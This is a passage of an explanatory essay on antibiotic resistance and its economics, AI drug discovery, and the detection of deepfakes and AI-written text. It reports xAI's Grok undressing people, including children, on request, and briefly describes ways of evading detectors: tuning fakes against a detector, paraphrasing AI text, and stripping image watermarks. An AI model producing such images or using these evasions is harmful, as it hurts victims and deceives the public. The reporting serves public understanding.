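Every six hours, the resistant bacteria double and the ordinary ones fall to a tenth, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary grows by a factor of 20. It starts at one to a hundred million and reaches one to one after about 37 hours. By then the patient probably feels much better, because fewer than 2,000 bacteria are left. The immune system usually kills the survivors, which is why antibiotics cure most people. If it doesn't, the resistant bacteria will bring the total back to a billion about five days later, and the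 same drug will no longer work.

The same arithmetic explains why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one cell in $10^8$ resists the first drug, and one in $10^8$ independently resists the second, only one in $10^{16}$ resists both. A billion bacteria are very unlikely to include one. But bacteria can pass genes to each other on small loops of DNA called *plasmids*. One plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs, so a cell can acquire all of it in a single step.

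In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues at Harvard filmed bacteria evolving resistance on a "mega-plate", a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes how it works. The dish holds bands of jelly with increasing doses of antibiotic, under a thin soft layer in which bacteria can swim. The bacteria start in a band with no drug. Once they have used up the food there, only resistant mutants can move into the next band, where they multiply until a descendant can survive in the band after that.

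The original run, which *Spatial structure* calls pivotal, used the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the antibiotic trimethoprim. In about ten days, the bacteria were growing in 1,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. When the researchers left out the bands with intermediate doses, the bacteria couldn't spread into the highest dose, so the weaker doses had been helping them reach it.

*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with ampicillin, a relative of penicillin. The bacteria reached the strongest band within nine days, and resistance in some of them had risen more than 400-fold, to levels like those in bacteria from patients. These experiments may understate how easily resistance develops. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller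 version of the plate, notes that it tested a single laboratory strain and didn't capture gene transfer between bacteria, a major route by which resistance spreads in hospitals.

### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when mould contaminated one of his dishes. He published his results the next year, but few people paid attention, and he couldn't concentrate the drug. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain concentrated it and published their results in 1940. Factories soon produced penicillin on a huge scale. They did so during a war, when "ordinary economics are in abeyance", as Fleming said in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945).

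Fleming ended the lecture by warning that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by giving them too little penicillin to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr. X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little, and infects his wife with the resistant streptococci that survive. She gets pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. His moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

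Fleming may have foreseen the danger of overuse earlier. Bill Frankland, a former student of his, told Imperial College London that he remembered Fleming predicting in a 1936 lecture that doctors would overuse antibiotics and bacteria would become resistant. Frankland was 106 when he told the story, so it is weaker evidence than the printed lecture. Overuse has turned out to be at least as important as underdosing. For several common infections, trials have found that short courses cure about as many patients as long ones. The extra days of a long course expose harmless bacteria in the patient's gut to the drug, and these bacteria can later pass on their resistance genes.

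Resistance often appeared within a year or so of a drug's introduction.

| Drug | Introduced | Resistance found in | Year | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | *Staphylococcus* | 1942 | 1 |
| Tetracycline | 1950 | *Shigella* | 1959 | 9 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | *Enterococcus* | 1988 | 30 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | *Staphylococcus* | 1961 | 1 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | *Klebsiella* | 1996 | 11 |
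| Daptomycin | 2003 | *Staphylococcus* | 2004 | 1 |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | *Klebsiella* | 2015 | less than 1 |

A drug can still be useful after the first resistant case appears. Resistance sometimes spreads very fast. At one London hospital, the share of *Staphylococcus* infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. But after more than 80 years, penicillin still works against the streptococci that cause most bacterial sore throats, and that Mr. X probably had. Vancomycin lasted unusually long partly because bacteria need several genes working together to resist it and partly because doctors used little of it until the 1980s.

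Some resistance is much older than the drugs. In 1940, before doctors were treating patients with penicillin, Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. In 2011 researchers reported finding genes for resistance to penicillin-type drugs, tetracycline and vancomycin in 30,000-year-old permafrost. Moulds and soil bacteria have been making antibiotics for far longer than people have, so other bacteria had already evolved ways to survive them. When people began using antibiotics as medicines, bacteria carrying these old genes gained a new advantage in hospitals and on farms.

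### Why need didn't produce enough new drugs

Companies have a weak financial incentive to respond to growing resistance by inventing more antibiotics. If a new drug kills bacteria that nothing else can, doctors want to save it for patients who have no alternative. That slows resistance, but it also means the drug sells very little.

Suppose a company needs $100 million a year to make a new antibiotic, monitor its safety and repay investors. At $5,000 per treatment, the company has to sell 20,000 treatments a year. If hospitals reserve the drug for 2,000 patients, the company earns $10 million. It could raise the price to $50,000, but American hospitals often receive a fixed sum for a patient's whole stay. An expensive antibiotic then comes out of the hospital's own budget, which gives it a strong reason to try something cheaper first.

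Resistance is also an externality. A person who takes an antibiotic for a sore throat that is probably viral pays a few dollars and risks a stomach upset, while the harm from any resistance falls mostly on others. Because the price of old antibiotics leaves out this harm, they are too cheap, which encourages overuse. New antibiotics earn their makers too little, because everyone benefits from having a working drug in reserve but hospitals pay only for the doses they use.

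The American company Achaogen is the best-known casualty. It spent 15 years developing drugs against resistant bacteria, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Antibiotics aren't profitable enough for big pharma to make more*. Its main target was CRE, a group of bacteria that can kill up to half the people they infect and that resist carbapenems, antibiotics doctors often save for last. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Achaogen's drug plazomicin, sold as Zemdri, on 25 June 2018. MedCity News reports that the drug brought in $783,000 that year, while the company's operating losses were more than $189 million, over 240 times as much.

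Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, less than ten months after its antibiotic plazomicin was approved. CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) reports that advocates saw this as more evidence of a broken market. Three months after the filing, the World Health Organization (WHO) added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines.

Achaogen also had problems of its own. The FDA approved plazomicin only for complicated urinary tract infections, where doctors usually have other options, and declined to approve it for bloodstream infections, where the need was greater. The company depended on stock-market investors, who lost patience quickly. Its failure doesn't prove that every new antibiotic is worthless to its owner, but it frightened investors away from other small companies, which now do much of the work of developing antibiotics. Alacrita, a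 consultancy, found almost no antibiotics in the 2025 clinical pipelines of the 20 largest drug companies, with GSK the main exception.

### Deaths, resistance and new drugs

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimate of the harm: in 2021, resistance killed 1.14 million people who would have lived if the same infections had been treatable. A wider figure, 4.71 million, includes everyone who died with a resistant infection and would have lived without the infection. Many of them were so ill that even a working drug would not have saved them.

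An earlier study estimated the narrower figure at 1.27 million for 2019. The number for 2021 was probably lower because infections other than COVID-19 fell during the pandemic, not because resistance was declining. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths in 2050 if no further action is taken.

Deaths from antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. Deaths fell among children because vaccines, clean water and better sanitation meant they caught fewer serious infections, not because the bacteria became easier to treat. These defenses are harder for bacteria to overcome than a single drug, and they reduce the need for antibiotics. Deaths rose among older people partly because there are many more of them.

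PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports WHO's finding that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections resisted antibiotics in 2023. Laboratories are more likely to test samples from very sick patients, or from people whose first treatment failed, so the share among all infections is probably lower. But resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics that WHO monitored, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. At those rates, a drug that failed against 10% of infections in 2018 would have failed against 13% to 20% in 2023.

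New drugs are not arriving fast enough to make up for this. The number in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) reports that in the 14 months to February 2025, regulators somewhere in the world approved four agents, developers abandoned ten, and five new ones entered trials. Three of the four approved agents were conventional antibiotics, and none of them met WHO's criteria for innovation.

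The most important of these criteria is that bacteria resistant to existing drugs are not already resistant to the new one. Otherwise, the new drug may be less effective from the start. WHO examined 27 conventional antibiotics in development, excluding those for tuberculosis, and found that only five clearly met this criterion. Ten more might, but there was too little published evidence to tell.

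Some good drugs do reach the market. In March 2025 the FDA approved gepotidacin, the first of a new class, for uncomplicated urinary tract infections. In *Journal Club* (Paterson, Anahtar and Scangarella-Oman, 2026), Nicole Scangarella-Oman of GSK, which makes the drug, explains that it blocks two bacterial enzymes about equally well. This should make resistance less likely because a single mutation is not enough, which is also why doctors combine tuberculosis drugs.

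### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

If low sales are the problem, the obvious remedy is to stop paying by the dose. England's health service began doing this in 2022 with two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. It pays each maker a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year, based on the drug's value to the health service rather than the amount used. The company therefore has no reason to push sales, and doctors can hold the drug in reserve without bankrupting its maker. The government has since extended the plan to the whole United Kingdom and raised the maximum fee to £20 million.

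The limitation is that Britain is only about 3% of the world economy. If every country paid in proportion, a drug that earned the full £20 million in Britain would earn roughly £670 million a year worldwide, which would attract investors. Britain's £20 million alone would not have covered a fifth of Achaogen's losses in 2018. And every other country has a reason to let someone else pay, because a new antibiotic will be there for its patients too. (This is the same problem as with the fire engine, but between governments.)

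A 2012 American law gave makers of certain antibiotics five extra years without generic competition. This helps a drug with large sales, but five more years at Zemdri's first-year revenue would have brought in less than $4 million. The PASTEUR Act, first introduced in 2020, would instead create subscriptions similar to Britain's, worth $750 million to $3 billion per drug over up to ten years. Such a subscription might have saved Achaogen, but five years after the bill was introduced, Congress had still not passed it.

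Nonprofit organizations can also take on some of the cost and risk. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) ran the main trial of zoliflodacin, a new kind of gonorrhea drug that the FDA approved in December 2025. The trial needed outside money because drug companies had little hope of earning back the cost of a one-dose treatment.

### Using fewer antibiotics, and using them better

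Farmers give antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster or to prevent disease in crowded barns. A British government committee warned in 1969 that this was producing resistant bacteria that could reach people. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, 37 years after the warning. The United States took 48 years, ending the practice in 2017 for drugs that are important in human medicine. Farmers had little reason to stop earlier, because they got the extra meat while the resistance mostly harmed other people.

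The bans reduced use. American sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock fell by a third in 2017. Lower use sometimes reduces resistance too, and some of the best evidence comes from Denmark. In 1995 it banned avoparcin, a growth promoter so similar to vancomycin that bacteria resistant to one generally resist the other. The share of *Enterococcus faecium* bacteria from chickens that resisted both drugs fell from 73% to 6% within five years.

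In pigs, vancomycin resistance stayed at around 20% for three years. Farmers were still using another antibiotic, tylosin, and the genes for resistance to both drugs were on the same plasmid, so tylosin use also maintained resistance to vancomycin. When farmers cut back on tylosin, vancomycin resistance fell to 6% in pigs too. The ban worked, but regulators had to know which resistance genes were linked.

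Many people still die because they can't get an antibiotic, so using less is not the right advice everywhere. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that improving health care for severe infections and access to antibiotics worldwide would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. They forecast that a steady supply of new drugs against *Gram-negative* bacteria, a large group with an extra outer membrane that keeps many drugs out, would prevent 11.1 million. The 92 million must include many deaths that resistance alone would not have caused, so the two figures don't only compare ways to fight resistance. Still, they suggest that the largest gains would come from wider use of existing defenses.

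### How far the AI-designed drugs have got

AI has made the search for new antibiotics much faster. In work published in 2020, James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT trained a model on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against *E. coli*. The model learned which chemical features were associated with killing bacteria, then screened millions of untested molecules. It identified halicin, a compound originally developed for diabetes that kills several kinds of resistant bacteria.

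Newer models can design molecules from scratch, but chemists may not be able to make them. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* describes a project by Collins's team that generated several million candidates against gonorrhea and *Staphylococcus aureus*. Filters for toxicity, potency and ease of manufacture left fewer than 5,000, and 90 of those looked feasible. The team found a firm that could make 22 of them, and six of the 22 killed bacteria or stopped their growth.

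| AI-found or AI-designed treatment | Target | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | Many bacteria | Mice |
| Abaucin (2023) | *Acinetobacter baumannii* | Mice |
| NG1 (2025) | Gonorrhea | Mice |
| DN1 (2025) | Resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* | Mice |
| MP20 and A1 (2026) | Gonorrhea | Laboratory tests |
| Omnii-1 phages (2026) | One patient's *E. coli* | One patient, result not disclosed |

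None of these drugs has entered a clinical trial, and Barzilay told Nature that "we still don't really have a new antibiotic". *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*, a review from August 2026, notes that halicin is still in preclinical evaluation six years after its discovery. According to Melis Anahtar, an MIT researcher who took part in *Journal Club*, the nonprofit Phare Bio is developing halicin further. The newest gonorrhea compounds come from the MIT group behind *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*. Researchers tested the best candidate on a small device that imitates human tissue (Nahas, 2026, *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*).

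The phages in the last row are the furthest along. A *phage* is a virus that infects bacteria but not human cells. Each phage attacks only certain strains, so doctors have to find one that matches the patient's infection, which can take too long. Radical Numerics (2026), a start-up, used an AI model called Omnii-1 to design phages for a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection. The bacteria had also resisted existing phage treatments, according to a New York Times report cited in Bender (2026), *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*.

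The FDA authorized the treatment for that one person, outside any trial. EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) reports that the phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company hasn't disclosed whether the patient got better. Bacteria evolve resistance to phages too, but the approach is promising because a model that could design a new phage in days might keep up with them. Regulators would then need a way to approve a treatment that keeps changing.

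AI models don't yet solve the problem of resistance. Anahtar said that her team's model doesn't predict how quickly bacteria will become resistant to a molecule, so researchers test for that afterwards. AI also speeds up only part of the work. GARDP (2026) estimates that one or two in 10,000 compounds at the earliest stage of research become approved drugs, compared with about one in ten drugs that enter human trials. That implies that 10 to 20 of the original 10,000 reach trials, and AI helps most with this early sifting. The trials still take years, and using AI to find a drug doesn't make patients respond to it any faster.

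A company that succeeds then has to sell a product that doctors are trying not to use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a review from October 2026, points out that AI can't by itself fix poor commercial returns or the restrictions on using new antibiotics. Achaogen had already discovered its drug, completed the trials and won approval when it ran out of money.

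## Detecting deepfakes and AI-written text

A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered so that it looks or sounds real. A deepfake detector can lose most of its accuracy as soon as forgers switch to a new *generator*, the AI model that makes the fakes, whereas some antibiotics still work decades after doctors saw the first resistant case. Even a perfect detector would do little to help some victims, because a fake nude photo can humiliate someone even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

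### What detectors look for

Many deepfake generators enlarge a small image into a big one, which leaves regular patterns between neighboring pixels that a camera doesn't produce. Fakes can also contain physical mistakes, such as shadows that point in different directions or lips that don't match the words. When Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) labeled videos by hand for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, they treated poor lip-syncing as a main sign of forgery.

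Most current detectors are *classifiers*. A developer trains a neural network on many real and fake examples, and it learns whatever features separate the two. Those features may have nothing to do with forgery. If most of the fakes in the training set have lower picture quality, the network may learn to flag low quality. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts like this.

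A classifier trained on only one generator's fakes often misses another's, because generators leave different traces. Social networks also shrink and recompress uploads, which discards the fine detail that contains many of these traces. Researchers usually measure the effect with *AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the image detector of their own company, BitMind. Its AUC was 0.936 on original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking.

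Forgers can also test a fake on the detector and adjust it until it passes, as Graham feared spammers would do with shared filters. In *Nearly Solved?* (2024), an attack that used only a detector's outputs succeeded about 70% of the time against one model and about 30% against another, which relied more on the overall content of the image. But the second model classified only 60% of the items in a standard test correctly, so it was a weak defense even without an attack. A company can limit how many files a customer checks, but nobody can enforce that limit on a detector that forgers have downloaded.

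### From the 2020 challenge to Deepfake-Eval-2024

Facebook ran the first big public test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), 2,114 teams took part. They could train their detectors on 119,154 ten-second clips, most of them face swaps that Facebook had made using people who had agreed to it. Facebook ranked the teams on 10,000 hidden clips, half of them fake. Half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and the organizers had altered many of the others, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding a dog mask.

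The best score on the public test clips was about 83%. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) reports that the top five teams reached at most 70% on the hidden clips, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Their detectors also made more mistakes on people with darker skin.

Chandra and colleagues then tested detectors on fakes in circulation. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection site. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Most had scored close to 1 on those sets, so their AUC fell to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

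Commercial detectors did better, and the best one for images was right 82% of the time, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), which also improved a simple open-source method from 63% to 81%. No commercial product reached 90% on images, video or audio. Chandra and colleagues thought 90% should be possible, because their trained analysts disagreed with each other on fewer than 10% of items. The test was probably harder than everyday use, since people tended to submit files they couldn't judge themselves.

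### What the 2026 tests found

Generators can now produce a whole scene from a sentence of text, and many detectors were not trained on such videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 imitations of 271 real clips, each showing a single person speaking. They then tested nine published detectors on them. One that had scored 0.943 on an older set of face swaps scored 0.498, and the best scored 0.697.

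Some detectors did worse than guessing. One scored 0.136 on clips from xAI's generator Grok Imagine, which means that when a real video was paired with a generated one, it rated the real video as more likely to be fake 86% of the time.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of face manipulations, so the result is mainly a warning about old training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on videos from a new generator, HunyuanVideo. Its score rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Google's Veo 3.1, although its training included videos from neither. But retraining on videos from a different generator, LTX, slightly lowered the average score, and nobody knew in advance which generator's videos would help.

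BitMind tries to solve this by constantly retraining its detector. It runs a competition that pays some participants for producing fakes and others for catching them, and new fakes enter it within hours. On generators that an older version of the detector had never seen, a newer version raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. On Chandra and colleagues' videos it scored 0.822, a little above the best earlier commercial result of 0.79. This is a company's test of its own product, but Miyachi and Uys also reported an unfavorable result. When they set the detector to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, it caught just 24% of the fakes.

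People don't do much better. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognized 52.6% of the new fakes but also called 24% of the real clips fake. The paper calls 52.6% barely above chance, which is slightly too harsh, because someone who labeled 24% of clips fake at random would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. The volunteers caught 25.2% of the clips from one generator, a version of LTX that animates a still photo, so they could hardly tell those clips from real footage.

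Several detectors did fairly well on those same LTX clips, scoring around 0.8, while people spotted 76.5% of the Grok clips that fooled most of the software. People and programs seem to detect different things, so a combination might beat either alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where users pool their clues, and its title suggests that groups may also do better than individuals.

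Viewers' accuracy depends heavily on the material. For *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge historical scenes, film clips and nature footage, and they were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of the videos that AI had made from a still image but only 43% of those made from text, and they called 36% of the real footage fake. In Shykula and colleagues' test, by contrast, videos made from a still image were the hardest to recognize.

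General-purpose chatbots are no substitute for a detector. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### AI-written text

Detectors have even less to examine in text than in video, because text has no pixels, shadows or lip movements. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, but people with a small vocabulary also write predictably. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-written.

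OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its own classifier for detecting AI-written text in January 2023. It caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, the classifier would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 human-written ones, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of low accuracy.

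Newer products are much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best detector they tested, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. Rewording can still get AI text past many detectors. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found that running AI text through a paraphrasing program cut the share that one detector caught from 70% to 5%.

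The companies that run the models have another source of evidence, because they can see who uses them and for what. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Ahmed quotes a researcher's view that the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print. The editors missed the fabrication, but OpenAI could look at the operatives' accounts. It couldn't have done this if they had used an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately.

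### Why most alarms are false

Scanning every upload to a platform can also produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all uploads are real. Suppose that 1,000 of one million videos are fake and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake videos and 95% of the real ones. It catches 950 fakes but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 real videos, so fewer than 2% of the videos it flags are fake.

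In general, if a share $p$ of the videos is fake, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the fakes and a share $f$ of the real videos, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

When fakes are rare, the result depends mostly on $f$, the false-positive rate. The table uses the same million videos, and its second row uses the 24% that BitMind's detector achieved at its strict setting.

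| Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 24% | 1% | 240 | 9,990 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Facebook's researchers made the same argument in 2020 and thought that fakes might be rarer than one video in a million. At that rate, the 95% detector would raise about 53,000 alarms for each fake it caught. (Spam filters never had this problem, because most email was spam.)

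Detectors are much more useful once someone has narrowed down the files. If half of the suspicious videos that readers send to a newsroom are fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms will be right. A journalist with time to investigate can treat an alarm as one piece of evidence and look for the original footage before publishing, but a platform can't investigate 50,000 alarms per million uploads.

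### Watermarks and signed records

Marking AI output when a model creates it can make false alarms extremely rare. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a watermark for text. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to put half of the vocabulary on a "green list", then nudges the model toward green words. A human writer who doesn't know the list will use green words about half the time. In a 200-word passage, that means about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of

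$$\sqrt{200\times0.5\times0.5}\approx7.1.$$

A passage with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. This would happen by chance in roughly one in 100 million passages, which is rare enough for a platform to act on.

However, a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made the work. Rewording weakens a text watermark, and people running an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. Companies may also hesitate to use one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark ready but hadn't released it, partly because nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a survey said it would put them off. Google does watermark its AI output, using a system called SynthID that makes small changes to words, pixels or sound. By May 2025, SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items. Image watermarks survive some cropping and compression, but researchers have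 removed them by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model clean it up.

Signed records take the opposite approach and help honest people show where a real picture came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera computes a short fingerprint of the photo, adds details such as the date and device, and signs the whole record with a private key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, and it won't match the signed one if someone has changed the picture without recording the change.

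A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because someone can photograph a fake on a screen. The signing device can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' C2PA certificates after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Most genuine photos have no signature, so treating unsigned pictures as fake would discredit them too.

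More cameras now have C2PA built in. Leica sold the first such camera in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone has signed every photo by default since 2025. AI companies such as OpenAI also attach the records to their output. But the records are useful only if people see them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. California passed a law that year requiring large platforms to show such records from January 2027.

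### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of actresses swapped in. Reddit banned such videos within a few months, but they kept appearing on other sites. By 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Virginia outlawed sharing pornographic deepfakes that year.

A federal law took much longer. In January 2024 users of X spread fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act later that year, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Starts Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) dates President Trump's signing of the law to 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to prepare and must now remove an intimate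 image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. People who post the images can face criminal charges.

A national duty on platforms therefore came about eight and a half years after the first serious harm. The delay came mostly from incentives. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, and the victims were mostly individual women with little power to make anyone act. None of the delay was spent inventing a detector, because the law covers both real and fake intimate images and platforms don't have to tell them apart.

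People were harmed during the year of preparation. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the blog Techdirt that around the turn of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was altering photos on request to undress people, some of them children. Police later arrested several people for using it to make child sexual abuse material, and victims sued the company. The criminal part of the Act was already in force, but the 48-hour rule wasn't.

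The FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the platforms' duties, opened a website on 19 May 2026 where victims can complain if a platform hasn't removed an image after 48 hours. The agency also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It objected that the companies had no process for removing images, not that they sold the tools.

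Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the ban. Masnick, who condemns the apps, thinks the company has a good case because the law is so broad that it probably violates the First Amendment. If the court agrees, victims in Minnesota will still have to wait until someone has posted an image before they can get it removed, and by then classmates or colleagues may have saved copies.

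### Cloned voices

Software can imitate a voice from a short recording. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like the boss of its German parent company. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video meeting in which the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. More recently, fraudsters have impersonated the governor of the Bank of Italy to sell investments, according to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*.

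Listening carefully offers little protection against AI voice clones. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. It is harder to say how much money people lose to voice-clone scams, and victims may never learn that the voice was artificial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes AI-assisted scams and blackmail as well documented but says that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

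The best defense is a habit of verifying requests for money. Someone who gets an urgent call can hang up and dial a number they already have, and a company can require a second person to approve large transfers. Neither step depends on recognizing a fake, so better voice clones don't weaken them. But people have to remember the rule while a voice they trust tells them there is no time. The defense costs almost nothing, but seven years after the British case it still depends on each family or firm adopting it.

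Regulators have moved more quickly against AI-cloned voices in robocalls. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The company that put the calls on the network had given them the top grade for caller authentication. Within about three weeks of the calls, the FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices covered AI clones. The wider problem of impersonation is still unresolved. In September 2026 the FTC was asking for comments on whether to change its rule on impersonation scams to address the role of online platforms, Newsroom America reports.

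### Elections

Deepfakes disrupted the 2024 American election much less than experts had expected. Experts had warned that deepfakes would make candidates appear to say and do things they hadn't, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The New Hampshire call was an exception. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year and found that half had no deceptive purpose. They thought cheap editing or ordinary lies would have worked about as well for the rest.

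The 2026 midterms were a harder test because the fakes were better and campaigns used them openly. By October, spending on AI-generated political ads had passed $137 million. Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). At least 29 states had restricted AI in campaign ads, and 85% of Americans polled in March expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*).

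The ads don't seem to have worked. Republicans lost in races at every level, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. His win doesn't prove the ads had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. But if deepfakes could easily swing elections, that much spending should have had a clearer effect.

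The harm was smaller than people feared mainly because persuading voters is difficult, not because detectors or other defenses stopped it. Most voters had already chosen a side, and an ad that shows a candidate in an absurd scene doesn't fool many people. The state laws may have discouraged some fakes, but the campaigns still bought plenty.

Fakes can also make people doubt real footage. Before the vote, experts raised this concern in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). In the two 2026 experiments, viewers called 24% and 36% of the genuine videos fake. A politician caught on camera can exploit that doubt by dismissing the footage as misinformation. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans and found that it helped politicians survive scandals reported in text, but not on video. They ran those experiments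 before anyone could make a convincing video from a text prompt.

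## Leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals: hidden harm from profitable products

Lead and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), can't adapt as spammers and bacteria do, so a defense that works once will keep working. That should have made them easier to control, but American drivers burned leaded gasoline for more than 60 years after a chemist warned the government about it. The damage was hard to see, and for decades the companies that profited from lead funded almost all the research on its effects.

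### How lead got into gasoline

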